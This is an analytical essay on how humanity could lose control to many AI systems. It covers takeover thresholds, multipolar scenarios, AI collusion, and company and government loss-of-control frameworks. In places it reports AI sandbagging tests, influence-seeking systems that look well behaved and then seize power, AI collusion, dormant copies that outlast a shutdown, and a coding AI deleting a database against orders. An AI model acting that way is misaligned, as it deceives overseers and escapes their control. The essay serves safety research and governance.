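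In a 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, Critch named competition among many AIs and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* explains his comparison with pollution. People dislike everyone else's exhaust fumes but still drive to work, because each driver gets the full benefit of the trip and bears only a tiny part of the harm. Similarly, each AI might serve its owner well while the harm to everyone else adds up.

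### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger doubt that a world with only one powerful AI would last. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after one person or institution can delegate work effectively to a powerful AI, others will have incentives to share control of it or to build their own. The first AI's makers can also earn money by selling copies.

If the thesis is right, learning to align single AI systems could make problems between systems arise sooner. A company can't sell a powerful AI that ignores what its customers want. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology*, Critch therefore expects powerful AI to spread through the economy as soon as researchers learn to align it. Researchers would then have little time to work out how millions of systems might interact. He also thinks companies will pay to align single systems because it is profitable, but may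 have no such reason to solve the problems that arise between them.

Danger can even arise from systems that are harmless separately. In the earlier example from Critch and Krueger, group A's system becomes prepotent by learning from an algorithm that group B has published. Neither group takes precautions, because neither set out to build a prepotent system. Even if some members of both groups see the risk, each group may have good commercial reasons to continue.

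Critch and Krueger call the build-up of such ingredients "AI pollution", and want trusted assessments of whether public algorithms and hardware could combine into something dangerous. That would be a lot of work, because even twenty published components can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Critch and Krueger describe two views of whether ordinary diplomacy could manage a world of many powerful AIs. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' use of trading algorithms. Critch and Krueger don't choose between these views, but recommend preparing for the pessimistic one. The ozone case is less encouraging than it looks, because 14 years is a very long time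 in AI.

### Christiano: two ways to lose control without a conqueror

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano doubts that catastrophe will come from one powerful AI that quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He expects AI to be in fairly broad use by then, though he thinks broad use becomes less likely the faster AI progresses. He describes two ways people could lose control without a single dominant AI.

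One scenario begins with targets that are easy to measure. A police department can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Machine learning is very good at meeting measurable targets because a system can try many strategies and keep those that raise its score. A police AI might reduce complaints by preventing crime, but it might also suppress the complaints or hide the department's failures.

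At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to help make these corrections, and they train it to meet another measurable target. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states may slow their use of AI, but they quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

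No actor here has a decisive strategic advantage. For most of the story, the technology isn't prepotent either, since states that slow down fall behind only because others don't. The technology would become prepotent only later, if people could no longer change course even by acting together.

The other way begins in training, where developers keep the systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because people will then give it more to do. Testing for good behaviour may therefore favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved. People could use other AI systems to detect them, but the monitoring systems might seek influence too.

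For a long time the influence-seekers are useful, though occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few systems, their failure disrupts others, and the influence-seekers gain more from seizing power in the confusion than from continuing to cooperate. They don't need to plan this together in secret, because the same crisis changes all their incentives.

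Before the crisis, a united humanity could still reduce its dependence on these systems, although Christiano thinks this might be very expensive. Afterwards, people face many powerful systems they probably can't get rid of. If those systems then transform the Earth, they are prepotent as a group, but none has a DSA unless it can also defeat the others.

Christiano later gave a reason why human agreement might not be enough to reverse a handover of work to AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that opposed going back, and together these AIs would be much more powerful than humans and could stop them from undoing the change.

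### Critch: the production web

Critch's scenario, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), begins with a useful product:

1. Technology companies sell AI assistants that can manage a firm's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Firms that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated firms trade with one another, since they can agree deals faster. They include mining, construction and power companies, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything.
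3. Together, these firms can operate without anything from outside. Critch calls them the "production web". Software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous payments to leave.
4. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms are harming anyone.
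5. People eventually realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they cannot stop the firms, whose sites are widespread, well defended and essential to everyday life.
6. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live on the Earth.

The production web is prepotent by the fifth step, and by the sixth it is misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) in Critch and Krueger's sense. None of this requires any firm to have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

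In other versions of Critch's story, engineers' jobs disappear before managers' jobs, or banks automate instead of losing their customers. The outcome is the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Similarly, shutting down or aligning one firm in the production web would not stop the others.

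In the version where the banks adapt, people could still stop the web at one stage. Governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries must do the same or decline economically. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

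At this stage the web may not be prepotent. The unanimity condition assumes that even the people who depend on the firms would agree to the shutdown, so no humans would resist it, and its success would depend on how well the firms could defend themselves. A real government would have to overcome both the firms and their human supporters, so it may lose control long before humanity as a whole does.

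One objection is that caring for humans need not cost a firm much. Suppose that most firms reinvest everything they earn, while one spends a tenth of its earnings on human welfare and therefore grows 10% more slowly. By the time its rivals have grown a thousandfold, it has grown about five-hundredfold and is still large enough to support many people. This objection is weaker in industries where the fastest or cheapest firm wins every contract, because even a slightly slower firm might get no business.

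### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's firms pursue goals that nobody intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did the job its users gave it.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people to keep them running, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

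In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of economic output, and workers' pay equals about 60%. Companies must therefore attract human customers and workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn and spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still live well for a time on investments or state benefits while their share of economic power shrank.

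States depend on people too, for taxes as well as for soldiers and officials, who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position, and automated police would leave its citizens with less power to protest.

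An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas without human believers, such an ideology might survive the destruction of its followers.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to correct another can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They conclude that humanity could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and that people might eventually be unable to obtain even food and shelter.

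None of this requires an actor with a DSA. The loss of influence is also not prepotent until no combination of people can make the AI systems obey. Before that point, if every official, shareholder and voter agreed to restore human control, the officials could order the police systems to stand down and the shareholders could change what their companies did. "Effectively irreversible" is therefore broader than "prepotent", because it can also describe a change that people could reverse but never will.

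### Would people respond in time?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than an AI takeover or a coup because it is slow. A takeover or coup might become obvious only when it was too late, and powerful AIs or humans would be fighting to bring it about. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond, as long as the AI was not severely misaligned. The reply also argues that aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers, so refusing to hand over any decisions to it could be a grave mistake.

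An honest AI adviser could warn a shareholder that a company she partly owns is lobbying against her interests, find thousands of other shareholders with the same complaint, and draft a proposal for them to vote on. Honest advisers for rival governments could look for a treaty that each side prefers to continued competition. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing "AI delegates" that could represent people faithfully and keep up with faster competitors.

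However, advice alone would not guarantee action, as the slow response to climate change shows. An adviser might also have to refuse some requests, for example if the law forbade it to help citizens remove a government that had stopped serving them. If companies and ministries had much better AI than ordinary people, they could use it to defeat the proposals of people's advisers. Advisers would help most while people still had votes, property and legal rights.

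Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. In his view, people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly lead to protests, new laws or serious conflict well before AI itself had changed much.

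Jedlička is right that no society is likely to drift towards catastrophe without a struggle. But opposition does not always succeed, and both Christiano and Critch include it in their scenarios. In Christiano's, the public demands reform, but these demands are poorly directed. In Critch's, opponents of the production web fail because too many people rely on it. Jedlička's argument gives us reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI might also end badly. He offers his historical comparisons as illustrations, so they cannot show how often opposition would work.

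Another criticism is that the argument is too vague to test. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for the factual claims behind them. Rentier states, for instance, are a precedent, but they still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what a state would do if it didn't need people.

### People who could stop but don't

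A process can continue even though everyone would be better off without it. Suppose ten countries are automating their economies. With invented numbers, each country that continues gains 3 units of benefit, but its pollution does 1 unit of harm to each of the ten, including itself.

If all ten countries continue, each gains 3 and loses 10, for a total of −7. If they all stop, each gets 0. But a country that stops alone gives up its gain and still loses 9 because of the other nine, so it does better by continuing, even if its government regrets the situation.

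Stopping can make sense even if some countries don't agree to it. If four stop together, each gets −6, which is better than −7. But the six that continue get −3, so each of the four has a reason to leave the group. A lasting agreement would need some way to punish or compensate members tempted to leave.

These economies are not prepotent, because the ten governments could shut them down if they agreed to. A treaty can therefore solve the problem. If the machines instead ignored every government's orders and could defend themselves, an agreement would achieve nothing, and people would have had to act earlier or build the machines differently.

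Critch and Krueger call an AI "extinctive" if it leads to human extinction even though humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point. They place this category strictly between prepotent AI and MPAI, so people cannot stop the AI's transformation of the Earth but could still survive it. Suppose nobody can halt a spreading network of factories, but people can steer it away from farmland. If governments quarrel over whose farmland to protect until none is left and everyone starves, the network is extinctive.

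The ten automating countries don't fit this category, because they can stop the transformation itself. That leaves three ways in which AI could lead to extinction:

| Could people stop the transformation? | Could people avoid extinction? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | MPAI |
| No | Yes, but they fail to | Extinctive AI |
| Yes, but they fail to | Yes, but they fail to | Not prepotent, with no name of its own |

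Critch and Krueger describe avoidable extinction as "somehow willful" and set it aside. They expect most prepotent AI to be unsurvivable by default, which would make an intermediate category less useful. But that argument doesn't apply to the last row, where the AI is not prepotent. "Willful" is also a strange word for an outcome that every country in the example would make sacrifices to avoid.

Few real cases would stay in the last two rows until the end. As people died, the survivors would have fewer engineers, soldiers and working factories to help them stop the machines. The last ten thousand people might be unable to shut down a machine economy that eight billion could have. That economy would become prepotent because people had grown weaker, after most of the deaths had happened.

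### When do many AI systems count as one actor?

As Karnofsky warned, a balance of power among AI systems may not protect anyone if the systems can act together. In the earlier example of rivals with strengths of 40, 35 and 15, the two strongest would have a coordination DSA if they could act together.

Critch and Krueger count a human institution as a single party if it is organised enough for an AI system to treat it like one person, though they leave open how to decide when this is so. The same idea suggests that a group of AI systems is one actor if it can choose a common plan and get its members to carry it out, even when some could gain by breaking away.

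In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organisations cover the planet with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war. They are prepotent because people cannot stop any of them, but it would be misleading to say that they jointly have a DSA when they cooperate only by keeping a truce and each is preparing to fight the others.

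Similar behaviour is not enough either. In Christiano's cascade of failures, many AI systems turn on people at about the same time because the same crisis affects them all. This might look just like a planned attack to the people involved. But the systems may have no way to agree on what to do next, and they might start fighting one another as soon as human resistance ended.

Human supervisors may also mistake a shared error for independent confirmation. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that AI agents built alike can all fail on the same unusual input, reaching the same wrong answer with high confidence. This is a particular problem when developers use one AI to check another, because the check is much less useful if both have the same weakness.

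Similarity among AI systems would also make deliberate collusion easier. Suppose a plot would fail if any one of 20 AI systems reported it to humans, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the plot stays secret only 36% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, it stays secret 95% of the time. Using systems from different developers, trained in different ways, would therefore give people some protection. Rewarding a system that exposed a plot might also help, if people could offer something that served its goals.

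AI systems might also fail to collude for some of the reasons that states fail to make peace. Each may have private information about its own strength and may be unable to guarantee that it will keep its word once humans can no longer interfere. Better ways of checking promises could remove these obstacles. People would welcome them for enforcing their own treaties, but AI systems could also use them to collude.

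### What could keep competition from deciding the future?

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Nobody chose this for humanity, and nobody at the time could have organised a worldwide agreement to prevent it.

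Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that gave their users an advantage but that few people wanted.
- Strong coordination could let separate states do the same by agreement.
- A strong advantage for defence over attack could let each community live as it liked without fear of more competitive neighbours.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination, or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three will be absent. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a world government, a 30% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 20% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39%. These figures are illustrative, and Assadi does not argue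 for any particular estimate. Getting the result below 1% would require being very confident in at least one condition or fairly confident in all three. With an 80% chance at each step, it would be 0.8%.

Competition seems weaker than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks looser nuclear rules would make their economies more competitive. But Assadi suggests the present may be unusual. Most people now live well above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, but this surplus may not last if growth reaches its limits and population catches up. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate less efficient ways of life. If technology stopped changing, competition could start eliminating them again.

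AI could make either kind of future more likely. Digital minds that copied and modified themselves might evolve into better workers and lose any traits that did not help them compete, possibly including consciousness. A lasting AI institution could lock in a dictator's goals, but it could also preserve rules that people had chosen together.

A strong defensive advantage would prevent anyone from gaining a DSA and reduce the pressure to compete. But the same defensive technology could protect a machine economy from people who wanted to shut it down. In Critch's production web scenario, the facilities are hard to shut down partly because they are so well defended.

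A world government would avoid that problem if it came early enough and kept control of its AI. States might form one voluntarily, or one state might create it by conquest, which would require a DSA. Assadi warns that trying to protect human values from competition could increase other risks. A government with no rivals could also do lasting damage if its leaders chose badly.

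## Can either threshold be recognised in time to act on it?

People probably could not be sure that anyone had crossed either threshold until it was too late to respond. Saying that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), or that an AI is prepotent, means predicting who would win a contest. Because that contest has not happened, people have to rely on indirect signs, such as who owns the most computing power and whether AI still needs human workers. Governments and AI companies mostly use simpler triggers, such as what a model can do in tests. These are easier to measure, but some are met too early and others measure the wrong thing.

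### Contests that have not happened

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how opponents would respond, and they may not know in advance whether they will unite or quarrel. Even with decades of hindsight, Bostrom was unsure whether the American nuclear monopoly had been decisive.

The actors also have reasons to mislead everyone else about their progress. A state that expects rivals to sabotage its AI project will try to look further behind than it is, and a weak state may exaggerate its progress to deter an attack.

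A worldwide shutdown drill would be the most direct test of prepotence, but even a successful one would leave some doubt, because an AI might cooperate with a drill and resist a real shutdown. If a real shutdown failed, people would learn that they couldn't stop the AI too late to act on it. They might also wrongly conclude that the AI was prepotent if the shutdown failed because a few governments refused to join in, since a united humanity might have been able to stop it.

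### How prepotence could go unnoticed

Critch and Krueger describe two ways in which developers might fail to recognise prepotence. In one, the AI is not prepotent when they release it but becomes so later. The developers may have too little information about what it is doing, pay too little attention to the information they have, or study that information carefully and still fail to predict the change. In the other, the AI is already prepotent when they release it, and the developers either never checked or wrongly concluded that it was not.

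Such a mistake makes a bad outcome more likely, because the developers will have planned their safety measures for a different kind of system. A company that expects to correct faults with updates, for instance, has little reason to find them all before release, but it may be unable to correct them if the AI turns out to be unstoppable.

Testing can make the problem worse by selecting for hidden abilities. Suppose ten of a company's 100 candidate models have a dangerous ability, and its tests detect nine of them. The company discards those nine, leaving one dangerous model that its tests cannot detect. Critch and Krueger point out that this can happen without any intention to deceive. A system that plans ahead might also learn to get around rules against releasing prepotent AI.

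There is some evidence of the second problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it might be meant to do badly on purpose to get deployed. Leading models also regularly recognise that they are being tested. A threshold that relies on test scores may therefore give a misaligned model a reason to fail the tests. This matters for METR's judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026, because that judgement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

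### Transformative, then prepotent, then unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger put the possible deployment events in order. If *T* is the time of each event, then

*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable)

The order follows from the definitions, since all unsurvivable AI is prepotent and all prepotent AI is transformative. People have fewer options after each event:

| Event | What people can still do |
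|---|---|
| AI becomes transformative | They may be able to stop or reverse the change |
| AI becomes prepotent | They cannot stop the change but may be able to redirect it |
| AI becomes unsurvivable | They can no longer prevent human extinction |

The warning period is the time between the first visible sign of a system's growing power and the point at which it becomes prepotent. In one hypothetical case, automated factories make half of the world's goods by year 2, and everyone can see this. In year 7, the last plant that needs human workers to make spare parts closes because a machine can do the work more cheaply. The factories are now prepotent, meaning that people can no longer stop them, but the closure looks like any other. In year 20, pollution from the factories makes human survival impossible. People could have stopped the factories only during the five years between year 2 and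 year 7.

There may be no warning period. If a laboratory accidentally released machines that copied themselves across the planet within days, all three events could happen at the same moment.

The middle event can also happen because people become weaker, for instance if they lose skills after years of relying on AI. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest tracking human literacy, numeracy, attention span, working memory and physical health. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Someone who watched only for AI gaining control would miss this.

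### What people could measure

Recognising a DSA would require measuring the gaps between actors in AI capability, computing power, economic output and military strength. Satellite images make computing power one of the easier of these to estimate, but it is only indirect evidence of who would win a conflict. Military strength is more direct evidence, but states keep much of it secret and cannot fully test it without a war. An observer would also have to compare the leader with all its opponents combined and judge whether any of them could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

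To recognise prepotence, an observer would start with what AI needs to keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five dependencies: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI would need all five to operate on a global scale, though some might be enough for it to survive locally. People could check whether they can still cut off each one, and how many human workers each one needs.

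Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might survive a power shutdown by leaving dormant copies on scattered devices, which would start again when people restored the power. People would have to find those copies before ending the shutdown, and a long power cut could itself kill a great many people.

The time governments take to agree can decide the outcome. Suppose engineers expect a network of AI systems to be able to defend and power itself in 26 weeks, and a worldwide shutdown would take 6 weeks to carry out. A shutdown that began after week 20 would finish too late, so the network becomes prepotent at week 20, even though it cannot yet defend itself. If governments needed 30 weeks to agree, they would have had to start talking 10 weeks before the engineers made their forecast. A government deciding when to act has to allow for those 30 weeks, which the unanimity condition leaves out because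 it assumes that everyone agrees at once.

Several of these indicators are useful for both thresholds:

| Indicator | What it shows about a DSA | What it shows about prepotence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in AI capability, output and military strength | Whether one actor is pulling ahead | Little |
| Location and ownership of data centres | Who controls the computing power | What people would have to shut down |
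| Speed of automated AI research | Whether a small lead could grow quickly | How soon AI might outgrow human control |
| Share of armies and industry that runs without people | Whether a ruler still needs human cooperation | Whether a strike could stop the machines |
| Time people need to agree and act | Whether rivals could unite soon enough | Whether people would use their power to stop AI while they had it |
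| Whether AI could survive a worldwide shutdown | Little, if its owner can still command it | Whether humanity can still stop it |

The same measurement can indicate that one threshold is closer and the other is further away. If one company put most of the world's AI chips in three data centres, it would be closer to a DSA, but humanity could shut down its AI by cutting power to three places. If those chips were instead split among a thousand firms in a hundred countries, no firm would be close to a DSA, but a worldwide shutdown would be much harder. A single score for "dangerous power" would hide these opposite effects.

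### Official definitions of loss of control

Neither threshold appears by name in the main official definitions, which use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies that term to AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

This definition compares AI with all humans, as prepotence does. It is a lower threshold because the AI does not have to transform the Earth, and people might still be able to stop it at enormous cost. If governments could stop a rogue AI only by turning off the internet for a year, that would be loss of control but not prepotence. The word "anyone" excludes a dictator's obedient AI, because the dictator controls it. The report accepts that someone might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, but that is different from a company using an AI it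 still commands.

Gruetzemacher bases his emergency plans on the same definition. When regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI. They have to prevent situations where regaining control is impossible, because no later plan would work. One way is to make sure that humans can always shut down power plants by hand. He describes this as removing the threshold for a DSA. It would also keep the AI from becoming prepotent, because it preserves humanity's ability to stop the machines.

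The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU AI Act, uses a much lower threshold. It refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that this may already have happened. In one case, a coding AI deleted a company's production database after its users had explicitly told it not to change anything. They could not reliably direct it, but they easily regained control.

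The EU definition therefore concerns people's control over a particular model, however powerful it is. It does not specify which people must lose control. If a company could still direct its model but the public could not, the definition would probably not apply, so it offers little protection against misuse by the developer.

Stix and colleagues found that definitions of loss of control disagree about how capable the AI must be and whether people could recover. One they quote, from the Gladstone Action Plan, is close to prepotence, since it describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". To separate the cases, they propose three degrees:

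- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An unstoppable but benevolent AI would fit none of these, because all three require harm. Requiring harm is reasonable for emergency planning, but it means an AI could become prepotent without registering on the scale.

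Unlike a single threshold, a scale can record gradual change. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, control would slip away gradually in most cases. Corrective measures no longer work at level 5 of the paper's warning scale, so warnings at the lower levels matter most.

### What the companies' frameworks measure

AI companies also publish frameworks that set their own thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

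Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closest to the idea of a DSA. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI, where fast progress could disrupt the "global balance of power". For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

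Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally produced a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. Neither test measures anyone's power over rivals, so a company ten years ahead of everyone else would cross the threshold at the same point as a company with five equal competitors.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised to delay development if it had a highly capable model, no competitor would soon have one, and it could not make a strong case that the risk was contained. The promise would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic therefore uses its lead as a threshold for deciding whether to delay, but does not treat the lead itself as a danger.

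Another Anthropic threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, so it depends on how the AI is used as well as what it can do. This threshold is more relevant to prepotence, because an AI that helps to train its successors may be able to weaken later human control. But it is far lower than prepotence, since the sabotage only has to make a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

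Of these frameworks, Anthropic's deals most directly with misuse by the developer. It recommends controls that would stop even malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from using AI to cause a catastrophe. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. A chief executive who planned to seize power would therefore help judge the danger, although the board and outside reviewers might object.

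OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of model capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them measures OpenAI's power over its rivals or includes misuse by OpenAI as a risk. OpenAI put abilities more relevant to prepotence, such as a model's ability to copy itself or prevent a shutdown, in a separate group of "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements. It includes risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

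According to Stix and colleagues, Google DeepMind also assesses capabilities, including those that could help an AI to "undermine human control". Such capabilities are a warning sign for prepotence, but they don't show whether humanity could stop the AI. The assessments also wouldn't detect a company using an obedient model to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

| Text | What it compares or measures | Does it cover misuse by the developer? |
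|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI against all humans | Not while the developer controls the AI |
| EU code of practice | Human control over a model | Probably not, under loss of control |
| Anthropic | Model capabilities and use, with separate promises that depend on rivals | Yes, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI | Model capabilities | Not as a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind | Model capabilities | Not through its measure of human control |

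### Should people act on a lower trigger instead?

Nobody can measure a DSA or prepotence directly, so it makes sense to act on something that comes earlier and is easier to see. *The International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on weak evidence may produce useless or harmful policies, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. Evidence can also be out of date by the time it is published. The report's chart on self-replication, published in February 2026, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken.

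A trigger set below the dangerous level of capability leaves time to act. The length of the tasks that AI agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If tasks of a certain length would be dangerous, a trigger at a quarter of that length gives two doublings, or 14 months, of warning. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same trigger would give only six months. A fixed trigger therefore gives less warning as progress speeds up, which is a reason to set it lower than seems necessary today. Sytsma's simulations for RAND also suggest that early intervention works best. People trying to reduce the risk may reach their point of no return long before any AI is prepotent.

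A trigger can still come too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, criticises the company's "critical" threshold for self-improvement, which requires progress to be five times as fast for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years' worth of normal progress before anyone had to stop. The post also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. The post proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate. This threshold is clearer, but in June 2026 METR's tasks were already too easy to measure the upper limit of the best models, so someone would first have to build much longer tests.

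Other triggers have tracked the wrong thing. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the limit six times in ten years, and the controls became less effective. Similarly, Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt, but decided in 2024 that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify them. It kept the ability as a trigger for further tests.

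A trigger that fires too often can also destroy trust. Critch and Krueger worry that too many unreasonable alarms would have a "cry wolf" effect, and Stix and colleagues have the same worry about calling minor failures loss of control. Suppose a trigger fires for 22 models, only two of which are dangerous. If each pause does 1 unit of harm and prevents any disaster the model would have caused, the pauses are worthwhile as long as each disaster would do more than 11 units of harm. A catastrophe that killed millions would easily exceed that. But the calculation holds only if people still obey the twenty-second alarm after as many as twenty false ones.

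Relying on a trigger to pause also assumes that a pause by one company would prevent the disaster. Anthropic's first policy promised to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. It changed this approach partly because less careful developers might carry on and set the pace for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's decision on whether to release a model with "critical" risk could likewise depend on whether a rival had already released a similar one. Such an exception makes sense for one company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can weaken every company's trigger.

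A company can act when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI treated a result as a warning because the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model. This approach does not require proof of danger, but as tests become less informative, companies may be unable to rule out anything. Anthropic met this difficulty in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

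Reports, shutdown drills, outside inspections and keeping human operators in power stations are all much less disruptive than halting development, so they can have much lower triggers. People could begin these while false alarms are still likely, and save the most disruptive measures for stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. A company might keep writing reports when it should have halted development, so someone outside the company has to be able to decide when reports are no longer enough.
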